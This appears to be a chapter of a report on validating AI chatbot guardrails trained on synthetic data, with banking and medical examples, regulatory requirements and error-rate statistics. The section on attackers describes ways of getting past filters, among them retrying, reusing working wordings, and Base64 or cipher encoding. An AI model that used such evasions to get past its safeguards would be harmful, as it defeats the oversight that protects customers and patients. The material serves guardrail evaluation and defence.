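Many banks will buy their filter from a vendor, which may refuse to reveal how the filter was trained. SR 26-2 still applies to vendor products. The bank, or an outside party on its behalf, should understand the product's design, development data and performance, then monitor whether it stays accurate. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes these expectations as "streamlined" compared with those of 2011.

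The older text is more useful to a validator because it describes what to do when the code is secret. The Federal Reserve and OCC advised banks to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking, and to analyse the product's performance using their own outcomes. Sensitivity analysis means making small changes to the input and seeing how the output changes. For the advice filter, a validator could start with "you should buy this fund" and change it step by step to "people your age usually buy this fund" and then "this fund is popular with people your age". If the score falls from 0.95 to 0.10 at one of these steps, the validator has learned something about the training data without seeing it.

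Banks may soon find it easier to accept a vendor's secrecy. On September 11, 2026, four US agencies proposed new guidance on third-party risk, with comments due by November 16. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), a bank could decide that other factors make up for a vendor's inability to share certain information. The bank would still be liable for what the vendor does on its behalf in regulated activities. The proposal treats a vendor relationship as higher-risk if disrupting it could lead to a non-trivial violation of law. A relationship with the vendor of a filter that keeps a chatbot from giving unlicensed advice seems to fit that description.

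The best compensating factor would be a test on the bank's own chatbot replies, labeled by its own compliance staff. The vendor has never seen those replies, so they count as data from a different site in the FDA's sense, and the bank can run the test without the training data. Public benchmarks are a poorer substitute because the bank cannot tell whether the vendor trained on them.

Such a test does not stay sequestered if the filter runs on the vendor's servers, because the bank hands over every test message the first time it runs the test. A vendor that saves the messages and trains on them will score better next year, and the bank won't know whether the filter has improved or has memorised the test. The contract should forbid the vendor from saving the messages for training, or the bank should run the filter on its own machines.

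The bank should also insist on knowing which models generated and labelled the training data. It needs their names to choose a benchmark model from a different family, and disclosing them reveals little of commercial value. If a vendor refuses even this, the bank will have only its own test results and no information to explain them.

Smaller banks may not have enough replies or compliance staff to run their own test. The proposed guidance would let banks manage third-party risk through a consortium, so several banks could pool real replies, remove the personal details and have one body keep the set from all vendors. They would need to replace the replies regularly, because each round of testing gives vendors another chance to learn what the set contains.

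## Whether synthetic training data are fit for purpose

An independent test can show how well a finished guardrail works. A strict reviewer could object that a guardrail trained only on synthetic data should never get as far as the test:

1. Training data must reflect the people who will use the product.
2. Text from a language model reflects the model, not those people.
3. A guardrail trained only on such text has therefore failed before anyone tests it.

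The opposing view is that only proven performance counts. A medical student learns from textbook cases that are tidier than real ones, but she still gets her licence if she can treat real patients. By the same reasoning, a filter that catches 95% of real violations is good even if all its training examples were synthetic.

### What the rules ask of training data

Michelle Tarver, director of the FDA's device centre, offers the best American support for the strict argument. According to MedTech Dive (2026), Tarver told a conference in April 2026 that AI algorithms must learn from data that reflect the intended population. This is the reporter's paraphrase, and it is stronger than the draft guidance Tarver was discussing.

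In that draft, the FDA says only that representative training data "promotes generalizability", meaning that the model is more likely to work on new patients. It gives firmer advice about validation data, saying that makers should, "as a starting point", ensure that these data sufficiently represent the intended patients. The draft also lets developers clean their training data by removing incorrect, duplicate or incomplete records, while test data should go through only the processing that real inputs will get. So the FDA already accepts training data that are cleaner than real inputs. If the training and validation data differ, the maker should identify and justify the differences. Users may also benefit from knowing if the training set included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. This advice would make little sense if an unrepresentative training set automatically disqualified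 a device.

If a submission includes synthetic data, the FDA wants a comprehensive explanation of how the maker generated them and why they are "fit-for-purpose". According to a footnote, such data are generally meant to reproduce the structure and relationships found in actual patient data. A maker who has never seen a real patient's message cannot make the comparison needed to show that its synthetic messages do this. The FDA could still adopt Tarver's stricter wording in the final guidance.

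The EU AI Act goes further than the FDA's draft. The European Commission's *Article 10*, which gives the amended text, requires training data as well as test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also take account of the geographical, behavioural and other characteristics of the setting where the system will be used. Once these duties apply to the symptom assistant, its filter could pass every test and still be unlawful because of its training data. The maker's best evidence that the data were "sufficiently" representative would probably be good results on real patients from every relevant group, so the opposing view is still useful here.

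The Act allows several data sets to meet these criteria in combination. This most naturally means that training sources can fill each other's gaps, for example generated emergencies alongside real routine messages. A developer who trains only on generated text gives up that option. The argument that a real test set makes up for a synthetic training set is weak, because the filter does not learn from test data.

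Article 10's reference to synthetic data has moved to a new article on checking systems for bias, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*. A provider may use sensitive personal data, such as health records, to find and correct bias only if other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data", cannot do the job effectively. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the change as extending the legal basis for this kind of processing. The preference for synthetic data is meant to protect privacy and doesn't imply that they are representative. The maker of the symptom assistant might want real messages to test whether the filter misses more heart attacks in women than in men. It would first have to explain why generated messages couldn't answer the question. It would have a good explanation, because those messages reflect a model's version of how women describe a heart attack.

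US bank guidance is vaguer. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies list a critical assessment of data quality and relevance among the tests a bank may run, and validators examine the choice of data when they judge whether a model's design is sound. The guidance sets no separate standard for synthetic data. The 2011 guidance was more specific. Banks were expected to track data that did not represent their own business, and to identify, justify and document any substitutes for real data, which would include generated chatbot replies.

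SR 26-2 also treats data from a vendor as a third-party product, just like a complete model, so a bank that pays for a generator's output has reason to ask how the generator behaves. For models whose design relies heavily on expert judgement, SR 26-2 recommends outcomes analysis to check that judgement. The instructions to a generator are largely somebody's judgement about how chatbots give improper advice, so SR 26-2 favours testing a filter trained on the generator's output over rejecting it at the outset.

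The OCC's November framework for examiners comes closest to naming the practice of training on synthetic data. According to Morrison Foerster, the framework says a bank's data governance may address representativeness and lineage (where data came from and what has happened to them since), and the bank may consider new data created through "synthetic generation", which would include training examples from a language model. But the passage seems more about tracking such data than judging whether they are good enough.

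### Representative or complete

A strictly representative training set would be of little use to the bank because it would contain so few violations. A random sample of 1,000 real replies would contain one violation on average and would have a 37% chance of containing none. Even a developer with unlimited access to real traffic would collect extra violations, which would make the filter much better but the training set less representative.

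Aviation has a more useful vocabulary. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, bases its guidelines for data-driven AI partly on the "operational design domain", the conditions in which a component is designed to work. For a system that spots runways, these might include altitude, visibility and the angle of the sun. EASA's guidance for machine learning also distinguishes completeness from representativeness. Data are complete if they sufficiently cover the whole domain, and representative if their distribution resembles the one in operation. Data from a thousand clear-weather landings at one airport might resemble most of a pilot's weekly landings but still be badly incomplete, because they leave out other airports and bad weather.

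When training a guardrail, covering all the relevant cases matters more than matching how often they occur. Those frequencies matter when setting the threshold or estimating the error rates. This helps developers who use synthetic data, because they can ask a generator for rare cases in any proportion. However, engineers can list the conditions a camera will operate in far more easily than anyone can list the ways to recommend a fund. In *BARRED*, the dimensions a model generates before writing any examples are an attempt at such a list, and anything missing from them will also be missing from the filter's training.

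These aviation rules do not bind banks or device makers, and they are still in development. EASA has proposed detailed specifications in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency is moving towards domain-specific requirements.

### Whether generated text reflects only the generator

Synthetic text partly reflects the model that wrote it, but it also reflects the instructions, any sample messages and the enormous amount of human writing that the model learned from. The model's training data probably include thousands of people's descriptions of chest pain, but the model lacks information about how the users of a particular product write, and how often.

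This matters most for the symptom assistant, because patients make typing errors, leave out important details or mention a symptom such as arm pain only at the end. The replies that the bank's filter checks are machine-written in real use too. If the bank generates training examples with the same model that runs its chatbot, their style may be almost right. They would still differ from real violations because the generator writes violations on request, while the chatbot starts giving advice partway through an otherwise helpful answer to a customer.

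### A bound on the error in real use

A theorem from the study of domain adaptation (training on one kind of data for use on another) makes the dispute more precise. In its standard form, from *A theory of learning from different domains* by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), it states that

error in real use ≤ error on synthetic data + ½ × distribution gap + best joint error.

Two filters that the developer's training method could produce may disagree with each other at one rate on synthetic messages and at another on real ones. Half the gap is the largest difference between those two rates for any such pair. The best joint error is the lowest sum of error on synthetic messages and error on real ones that any one of these filters could achieve.

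The proof compares the trained filter with an ideal filter, the one with the lowest total error on synthetic and real messages. Suppose the trained filter is wrong on 2% of synthetic messages. The ideal filter is wrong on 1% of synthetic messages and 2% of real ones, so the best joint error is 3%. The two filters can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so they disagree on at most 3% of synthetic messages. If half the gap is 10%, they disagree on at most 13% of real messages. The ideal filter is wrong on 2% of real messages, so the trained filter is wrong on at most 15%. That is the sum of its error on synthetic messages (2%), half the gap (10%) and the best joint error (3%).

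Estimating the gap requires real messages but not labels, because you can count how often two filters disagree without knowing which is right. Nobody can check every pair of filters, so researchers commonly train another classifier to tell synthetic messages from real ones. They test it on new messages, half of them real, and estimate half the gap as 1 − 2*e*, where *e* is the share it gets wrong. A classifier that can only guess is wrong half the time, so the estimated gap is zero. If the classifier is wrong 5% of the time, half the gap is estimated at 90%, and the bound in the example rises to 95%.

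An upper bound of 95% on the error rate guarantees practically nothing, and bounds this high are likely whenever generated text is easy to recognise. The true error could still be 3%, because the classifier may recognise synthetic messages by their perfect spelling, which need not affect whether a filter spots a heart attack. The theorem therefore doesn't justify concluding, before any testing, that the guardrail has failed. It does show that a good score on synthetic data doesn't by itself guarantee good performance in real use.

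The best joint error depends on how real messages are labelled. Suppose the generator labels a kind of sentence as allowed, but the bank's compliance staff treat it as advice. If such sentences make up 4% of both the synthetic and the real messages, every possible filter will misclassify them in one set or the other, so the best joint error is at least 4%. Comparing unlabelled messages would not reveal the problem, because the sentences are the same in both sets.

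The gap also grows when violations are much more common in the synthetic data than in real traffic. Developers often make half of the synthetic examples violations, whereas the bank's real share is 0.1%. A perfect filter and a filter that allows everything would disagree on 50% of the synthetic messages but only 0.1% of the real ones. Half the gap is then at least 49.9%, even if every generated sentence is perfectly realistic. The bank can avoid this problem by applying the bound to violations and harmless messages separately. It hardly needs labels for the harmless messages, since they make up 99.9% of its traffic, but someone has to find and label a collection of real violations. The bank can therefore learn quite a lot about false alarms from unlabelled traffic, but much less about misses.

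### Experiments with synthetic, real and mixed data

*A Little Human Data Goes a Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) gradually replaced human-made training examples with synthetic ones in eight datasets for fact verification and question answering. Replacing up to 90% made little difference to performance, but replacing the last 10% caused a severe drop. Adding as few as 125 human examples reliably improved models trained on purely synthetic data. Matching the gain from 200 more human examples took at least ten times as many synthetic ones.

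Fact verification, which sorts claims by whether the evidence supports them, is similar enough to a guardrail's task that the result is worth taking seriously. It suggests that training only on synthetic data is a poor choice once real messages are available. However, if half of the bank's 125 real examples had to be violations, someone would have to read about 63,000 replies to find them. The bank could use the filter's own scores to pick out likely violations, but that would leave out the kinds that the filter misses.

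Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023) trained models for ten text classification tasks on examples from ChatGPT and compared them with models trained on real data. The synthetic data worked less well for more subjective tasks and, within a task, for more subjective examples. Newer generators may have narrowed the difference, but the pattern is a greater concern for policies on advice, where two compliance officers may disagree about the same sentence, than for a rule against disclosing GPS coordinates.

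Synthetic data have done better as a supplement for rare categories. *The Parrot Dilemma* (Møller et al., 2024) compared human-labelled data with text from GPT-4 and Llama 2 on ten social science tasks. Human-labelled data generally did as well or better, but adding synthetic examples helped with rare classes in tasks with several categories. This is relevant to most guardrails, where violations are the rare class.

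Experiments on guardrails are consistent with this. Ilin and colleagues found that discarding the generated queries that looked least like real ones helped far more than generating extra queries. In *BARRED*, by contrast, training only on synthetic data greatly improved a small model's accuracy on human-curated items. None of those items came from live traffic, but the gain is still hard to reconcile with the idea that a guardrail trained this way has failed before testing.

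After a few weeks of operation, a bank could determine whether synthetic data are fit for training its own filter. It would train the same model on synthetic replies, on real replies and on a mixture, using the same number of examples each time, and then test all three versions on the same later batch of real replies.

### Dialects, languages and borderline cases

Models trained on real data can also work badly for some users. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that models trained on widely used collections of tweets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. People had labelled these real tweets, but the labels were biased against the dialect. Replacing synthetic text with real text would therefore not automatically fix how a guardrail treats such users.

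A different risk with generated text is that it omits dialect or caricatures it. Unless someone asks for variety, a generator tends to write standard, well-spelled prose. Translation solves only part of the problem. A developer can translate "I have chest pain that spreads to my arm" into flawless Hindi, but a real patient may type Hindi in Latin letters, mix in English words and call the pain "gas". Speakers of each language would have to read the examples and add their own. The problem mostly affects filters that read users' messages, because a bank controls the style of its own chatbot's replies.

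Synthetic data have an advantage in borderline cases. A generator can write two replies that differ in one phrase, one permitted and one forbidden, whereas a developer might wait months for such a pair to appear in real traffic. But labels are least reliable for these cases. The debate in *BARRED* rewrote some hard cases until they were easy, and the findings of Li and colleagues suggest that simply generating more subjective examples will not help much.

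Human labelling is therefore most useful for borderline cases. In its draft, the FDA asks makers to describe the expertise of those who label data, and recommends that each labeller judge without seeing the others' decisions. A language model can label that way too, but the maker could hardly describe its expertise except through test results. If compliance staff corrected the labels of 200 borderline replies, the filter would no longer be trained only on synthetic data in the strict sense, but the bank should readily accept that.

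### What a fitness-for-purpose argument would contain

The FDA's treatment of foreign data is a good model for judging synthetic data. The agency warns that training data from outside the US can bias a device if patients or medical practice differ there. It does not ban such data, but when a maker uses them for validation, the agency wants the maker to explain how those data compare with US data on how the disease presents, how common it is, how it progresses and who the patients are. The developer of a guardrail trained on synthetic data can answer much the same questions about generated text.

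| What the developer has to show | Suitable evidence | Possible without real messages? |
|---|---|---|
| Which messages the filter will meet | A list of languages, user groups, topics and forms of violation, partly by people who have not seen the generator's list | Yes, but it will have gaps |
| That the training set covers them | Counts of examples for each entry, with rare combinations included | Yes |
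| That the labels follow the policy | Blind labelling of a random sample and of extra borderline cases by compliance staff or clinicians | Yes |
| That the text resembles real messages | A classifier's success in telling the two apart, and the features it relied on | No |
| That the remaining differences are tolerable | Known gaps, their likely effect on misses and false alarms, and a control for each | Partly |

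The label check takes little work. If compliance staff read 300 random training examples and overrule the labels on 12, the estimated share of wrong labels is 4%, give or take about two percentage points. If they overrule 60 of 300 borderline examples, the instructions to the generator probably misstate the policy, and another 10,000 examples generated from the same instructions would repeat the mistake.

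Before launch, a bank cannot fully establish how closely its synthetic data resemble real messages. It might use replies from an older chatbot, or ask staff to put realistic questions to the new one. Either is better than nothing, but staff, unlike customers, know what the filter is for. At that stage, the bank can claim only that the synthetic data are fit for training a filter that must still pass a test on real messages. To claim that synthetic data can also replace real messages in that test, the bank would need to compare the two, which it cannot yet do.

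How complete the argument has to be depends on what the filter is for. For a filter that keeps a bank's chatbot from writing Python code, a one-page description and the label check could be enough. For the symptom assistant, clinicians should go through each emergency on the list and ask how patients of different ages and backgrounds would describe it. Even a large training set isn't ready if nobody can say how an elderly patient with diabetes would describe a heart attack, which may involve no chest pain.

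## Proving performance on real use

A bank could fill in every row of that table and still not know how often its filter is wrong in real use. SR 26-2 addresses this with outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with real-world outcomes. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies don't require a particular form of analysis. Development tests, monitoring reports and stand-alone back-testing can all count, depending on the model's objectives and the data available.

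The FDA's draft is far more specific. The maker should set the pass mark before the study, justify the sample size, report results by subgroup and give a 95% confidence interval for each main result. A percentage alone is generally not acceptable as the primary analysis, because it doesn't show how much the result could vary by chance from one sample to another. Banks may use all of these practices too.

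### What counts as the right answer

A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but no comparable event shows whether investment advice was improper. A customer may make money on a fund the chatbot was forbidden to recommend, or lose money after reading a permitted explanation of index funds. SR 26-2 has banks assess performance against a model's objectives, and this filter's objective is to stop replies that break the policy, regardless of how the investments perform. The outcome to record is therefore whether each reply broke the policy, and somebody has to read the reply to determine that. Rulings by a court or an ombudsman would carry more authority, but they come late and cover few cases. The bank could use them to check its readers' judgments.

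The answer also depends on whose policy the reader applies. *CourtGuard* (2026), which describes a system of language models that checks content against written policies, discusses a text that recommends cinnamon and raw egg for regulating blood sugar. A public benchmark labels the text safe, but the system classified it as unsafe because the policy it applied forbids false information presented as fact. The paper treats the benchmark's label as a mistake, but the label is a mistake only under that policy.

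A bank that relies on public benchmarks will partly measure the difference between the benchmarks' policies and its own. *FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a general safety filter from Meta, on questions that break Chinese financial rules. The filter's F1 score was 0.24, compared with an average of 0.76 on general safety benchmarks.

Readers also need enough context to judge a reply. "That one would suit you well" is advice if the customer asked about funds, but harmless if she asked about debit cards. The FDA wants device makers to state what information clinicians receive when they set a reference standard. The bank should give its staff the whole conversation, even if the filter sees only the reply. If the filter then fails on replies like this one, the failure is real, and the bank may have to include more of the conversation in the filter's input.

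### When experts disagree

Dou and colleagues had three financial experts label 1,050 exchanges independently, and the experts agreed on 86.9% of them. After discussion, they revised 108 labels and dropped 30 exchanges they still could not agree on. Dropping those 30 makes the test cleaner but a little easier than live traffic, which will contain exchanges just as doubtful.

The FDA asks device makers how they handle cases where the reference standard gives no clear answer. The bank could keep such cases and report its accuracy twice, once scoring them by majority vote and once counting every one as a filter error. With 30 such cases in 1,050, the two figures would differ by at most three percentage points.

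The FDA also asks how much judgements vary between readers, and how much one reader's judgements vary when they see the same case again. The bank can check a reader's consistency by mixing 50 replies the reader has already judged into a new batch. Overall agreement, like accuracy, is misleading when violations are rare. Agreement on the replies that at least one reader marked as a violation is more informative.

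Because violations are so rare at the bank, small labelling errors can greatly inflate the filter's measured miss rate. Suppose a careful reader recognises all 100 violations in a day's replies but wrongly marks 0.5% of the 99,900 harmless ones. That adds about 500 false violations to the 100 real ones. The filter correctly lets nearly all of the 500 through, and each is then counted as a miss. A filter that really misses 5% of violations would appear to miss 83%. A second person therefore has to check every reply that the first marks as a violation, without seeing the filter's decision.

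Masking reviewers from a model's output is difficult in a live service. *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* evaluates a model that flags suicide risk in real chats. The model caught 87.5% of the cases that human moderators judged risky and flagged 9.5% of the others. But the flags are there to help those moderators, so a flag may have prompted the decision used to score it. A check with GPT-4o mini supported the moderators' decisions, which makes the result more credible, but 87.5% is probably still somewhat too high.

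### Rare violations and empty audits

Give the bank's filter a miss rate of 5% and a false alarm rate of 1%. On an ordinary day it produces these results:

| | Breaks the policy | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flags (8.7%) are right, because violations are rare. Wrongly flagging 1% of the 99,900 harmless replies produces 999 false alarms, far more than the 95 correct flags from the 100 violations. In the peer-support chats, 46% of flags were right even though the false alarm rate was more than nine times as high, because about 8.5% of the cases involved a risk.

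False alarms are easy to measure. Staff could read 400 flagged replies and estimate the share of correct flags to within about three percentage points. Misses are much harder to measure, because the day's 5 are scattered among 98,906 unflagged replies. An auditor who read 1,000 of those at random would have about a 95% chance of finding no misses. Such a result is weak evidence that the filter works, because the same audit would still find none about 60% of the time if the filter missed half of all violations.

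### How many real violations a bank needs

To measure misses, the bank needs a collection of real violations. If the filter misses a share *p* of them, the chance that it catches *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, that chance first falls below 5% at 299 violations:

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495.

If the filter catches every violation in a random sample of 299, the bank can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. When there are no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 3 divided by the number of violations in the sample.

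If 1 in 1,000 replies is a violation, someone would have to label about 299,000 random replies to find 299 violations. That is only three days of traffic, but labeling them at one minute each would take one person about 623 working days. The bank cannot save time by using only violations from flagged replies, because the filter has already caught all of those.

A sample of 299 violations is a minimum. With the two-sided 95% interval that the FDA describes as typical, the number rises to 368. If the filter misses one violation, the bank needs 473 to support the original claim. A good filter can also fail by chance, since one with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of catching all 299. The FDA therefore wants the sample to be large enough that a good product is likely to pass. The filter in the table would miss about 15 of 299 violations, and the bank could then say only that the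 miss rate is probably between 3% and 8%.

This arithmetic treats each violation as a separate event. Twenty improper replies in one long conversation are closer to one observation than to twenty, and the FDA warns that ignoring such repeats makes confidence intervals too narrow. Three consecutive days are also a poor sample of a year. SR 26-2 mentions out-of-time testing, which uses data from a different period. The bank would get a better sample by spreading its 299,000 replies over several months, preferably including a bad week for the stock market, when customers ask different questions.

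Subgroups need more data. If the 299 violations divide evenly into ten forms, such as anecdotes and comparisons between funds, each form has about 30. Catching all 30 supports only a claim that the miss rate for that form is below 9.5%. The FDA does not expect statistical proof for every subgroup unless the manufacturer makes a claim about that subgroup, but it wants enough cases in each for the results to be meaningful.

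The bank still has to choose the pass mark, because neither SR 26-2 nor the FDA's draft gives a number. A guardrail with a 1% miss rate would let through about 365 improper replies a year, and one with a 5% miss rate about 1,825. The bank has to justify its choice by how much harm those replies could do.

### Sampling by risk score

Reviewers can read less by starting with the replies most likely to be violations. Suppose 1,000 of the unflagged replies score just below the blocking threshold and contain 3 of the day's 5 misses. Reading those 1,000 would find 3 misses, 60 times the number expected from a random audit of the same size.

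If the bank stops there, its estimate of the miss rate will be too low. It knows of 95 violations caught and 3 missed, which suggests a miss rate of 3.1% when the true rate is 5%. The filter confidently misclassified the other 2 violations, which are among the 97,906 replies with low scores. Such misses are likely to include forms of violation that the filter's training data left out, such as the anecdotes that the generator never wrote.

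To correct for this, the bank also has to read a random sample of the low-scoring replies and weight any violations it finds. If it reads 1,000, each stands for about 98 replies. It will most likely find no violations, which leaves the estimated miss rate at 3.1%. If it finds one, the estimate rises to 101 misses a day and a miss rate of about 52%. The method is right on average, but any single estimate could be badly wrong.

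Finding no violations in 1,000 low-scoring replies is also weak evidence, because there could still be as many as 294 misses a day among the rest. To show that there are fewer than 5 a day, the bank would have to read nearly 59,000 of these replies. Sampling by score makes violations much quicker to find, but it saves much less work when the bank wants to rule them out.

A different ranking helps if it doesn't miss the same conversations as the filter. The bank could use a judge model from another family, or look at conversations with customers who bought a fund within the next day. The second method would catch some persuasive anecdotes whatever their filter scores, but it would miss advice that customers ignored.

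### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of sampling on Ash, a mental-health chatbot. A language model judged 20,000 random conversations, from users who had agreed to share their data, four times each for signs of suicide risk or self-injury. Clinicians reviewed the conversations that the model had flagged but Ash's safety filter had not, and confirmed a risk in 80. The chatbot itself had offered crisis resources in 77 of these, so in three cases the user got none from either the filter or the chatbot.

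The filter had caught another 456 of the conversations that the judge flagged. If all 456 were genuine, it missed 80 of 536, or 15%, and the share is higher if some were false alarms. This filter was trained on real usage data, so real training data do not guarantee a low miss rate either. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for thoughts of self-harm. The filter missed later messages that used only the code, although the chatbot interpreted it correctly. A synthetic data generator would be unlikely to produce such a message unless someone had thought to ask for it.

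Clinicians would never have seen a case that both the judge and the filter missed, so Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians read 600 random conversations without seeing either system's output. Only 6 contained signs of risk. The judge had flagged all 6, but with so few cases the 95% interval for its catch rate runs from 54% to 100%.

The chatbot had also offered resources in all 6, so the team concludes that fewer than 0.5% of conversations involve a risk that gets no response. That figure is correct but less reassuring than it sounds, because only about 1% of the conversations involved a risk. The chatbot could fail to respond to nearly half of those and still stay below 0.5%.

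The audit also shows that clinicians' time limits this kind of work. In September, clinicians reviewed any conversation that the judge had flagged at least once in four runs. By December the team required three flags, because the clinicians could not keep up. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, Ash's maker, so the evaluation is not independent, but it is more informative than most benchmark scores.

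### Why blocked messages hide their outcomes

A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and a guardrail creates a similar gap. When the bank's advice filter blocks a reply, the customer never reads it, so the bank cannot observe whether she would have bought the fund, complained or asked a question that cleared up the misunderstanding. Compliance staff can still read the saved reply and judge whether it broke the policy, which is the outcome that matters most for this filter.

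The symptom assistant's flags are harder to check. Once the filter flags a message, the assistant stops asking questions, so the patient may never get to explain that the pain began after lifting weights. If she goes to hospital, the diagnosis is in the hospital's records, which the maker may never see. In suicide prevention, a correct flag can look like a false alarm if the person gets help and comes to no harm.

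Blocked messages, like the photographs that the FDA's hypothetical skin-disease app rejects, are not a random sample. A bank that studied only delivered replies would find the guardrail's misses but not its false alarms, so its audit has to include blocked messages as well.

Shadow running, which Anthropic used for its classifiers, avoids some of this because the filter blocks nothing, so conversations continue as they would without it. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber ran a guardrail this way on live traffic. The team also used the traffic to add legitimate requests to the guardrail's list of permitted purposes. A bank that used traffic to change its guardrail in this way would need a fresh batch of traffic for validation.

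During a shadow run, customers receive the advice the filter would have stopped, so collecting 299 violations means 299 improper replies reach customers. The run adds no harm if the chatbot was already operating without a filter, but collecting violations would be a bad reason to launch a chatbot without one. For a filter that looks for heart attacks, a shadow run is defensible only if another safeguard acts on the emergencies in the meantime. Instead of a shadow run, the bank could hold flagged replies for a few minutes while an employee decides whether to release them, but at 1,094 flags a day, that would take two or three full-time staff.

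### Ordinary users and attackers

An average miss rate applies to people who are not trying to get past the filter, but an attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 299 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, which raises the risk, because an attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse and share it.

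Uber's results show how far the two groups can differ. Its guardrail is a language model that checks each message against a description of what the chatbot is for. In tests, it approved 99% to 100% of ordinary requests, but also 15% of a general set of attacks. Of the five models Pal and colleagues compared on this set, it approved the most attacks, but they chose it because it was fast and rarely blocked legitimate users. They report that in production it wrongly blocks under 1% and wrongly allows under 2%. Those rates could be accurate even though the guardrail approved 15% of attacks in testing, which is the only figure an attacker would care about.

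Stress tests are the right tool for finding a guardrail's weaknesses, but their results are not average rates for real use. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) warns of this for its own guardrail, which caught 69% of violations in a deliberately difficult test set. Measuring that guardrail's performance in service would take a separate sample of ordinary traffic. In *NodeSyn* (2026), one filter missed 13.7% of human-written queries about self-harm and 56.4% of harder, generated ones. Neither figure is the miss rate for real users, but the difference reveals a weakness with indirect language.

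Generated text suits stress tests, which need difficult cases regardless of how often they occur in real traffic. The bank could report the success rate for each type of attack, the number of attempts before the first success and how serious the resulting advice was. One type to include is encoding. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark comparison of 18 guardrails, found them vulnerable to requests disguised with simple ciphers or Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. A customer might also ask the bank's chatbot to reply in Base64, which the filter may be unable to read.

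The weight the stress test deserves depends on who has a reason to attack. It is the main evidence for filters that block help with weapons. The bank should expect some attackers, such as a customer who hopes to claim compensation for bad advice, but most improper replies will probably come from ordinary conversations. The stress test also matters less for a symptom assistant, because few patients would try to hide a heart attack from it.

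### Tests on unfamiliar data

No outside evaluator appears to have published both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate of a synthetic-data guardrail on live traffic. The nearest independent evidence comes from tests of general safety filters on public benchmarks. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared four of these filters on the same items, about half of them harmful, from six benchmarks. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless ones. ShieldGemma, a Google filter, wrongly flagged 3.8% of the harmless items but missed 50.2% of the harmful ones, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

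Hu also shows that the best choice depends on prevalence and on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If the bank had to choose between these two filters and their error rates carried over, ShieldGemma, which has more misses but fewer false alarms, would be better until a miss was about 64 times as bad as a false alarm. At a prevalence of 50%, Llama Guard 3 would be better even if the two errors were equally bad.

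But error rates often change from one test set to another. *TRACE* reports the opposite pattern for ShieldGemma, with far more false alarms than misses. Both results can be right, because the test sets differ in content and policy. A bank therefore cannot copy either filter's published error rates into its own validation report.

*FinGuard* is closer to the bank's case, because AI models wrote and labelled its training examples from financial regulations. On the developers' own benchmark, it reached an F1 score of 0.90 for customers' questions and 0.85 for chatbots' replies. The 0.90 is less impressive than it looks, because 73% of the questions break the rules. A filter that flagged every question would score 0.84, the same as *FinGuard* before its last stage of training. The score for replies is much stronger evidence, because flagging every reply would score only 0.47.

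Dou and colleagues also had experts write 100 forbidden questions based on policy documents not used in the filter's training. The filter's F1 score fell to 0.68, meaning it caught 52 of the questions and missed 48. After further training on synthetic questions generated from those documents, it missed only 12. This is good evidence that synthetic data can teach a filter a new policy. But the test set contained no harmless questions, so it could not show whether the extra training caused more false alarms.

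A filter's advantage over its competitors can also be smaller on data that its developer didn't produce. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025), a study funded by the health company Verily, tested Verily's crisis filter on simulated messages. The filter missed 9 crises, while OpenAI's moderation filter missed 523. On a dataset from NVIDIA, Verily's filter still missed the fewest crises (7, compared with 47 for OpenAI's), but it raised 56 false alarms, up from 7 on the simulated messages and more than OpenAI's 40.

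| Guardrail | Tested by | Test data | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Hu | Six public benchmarks | 34.5% | 4.8% |
| ShieldGemma | Hu | Six public benchmarks | 50.2% | 3.8% |
| PolyGuard-8B | *TRACE* | Prompts from a new benchmark | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| *FinGuard* | Dou and colleagues, its developers | 100 expert-written violations | 48% before further training, 12% after | Not tested |
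| Uber's guardrail | Pal and colleagues, its developers | Live traffic | Under 2% | Under 1% |
| Ash's safety filter | Stamatis and colleagues, mostly its maker's staff | Real conversations flagged by a judge model | At least 15% | Not reported here |

Developers' false alarm rates need particular care, because the harmless messages used to measure them can be far too easy to classify. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives average rates of 0.01% to 0.04% for replies, measured on datasets made up largely of mathematics, coding and general questions, few of which come near a forbidden subject. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), one detector used a threshold set on the developers' own benchmark and flagged between 11.6% and 20% of about 1,000 real chats, while another version flagged none. The team had already removed chats with known unsafe keywords.

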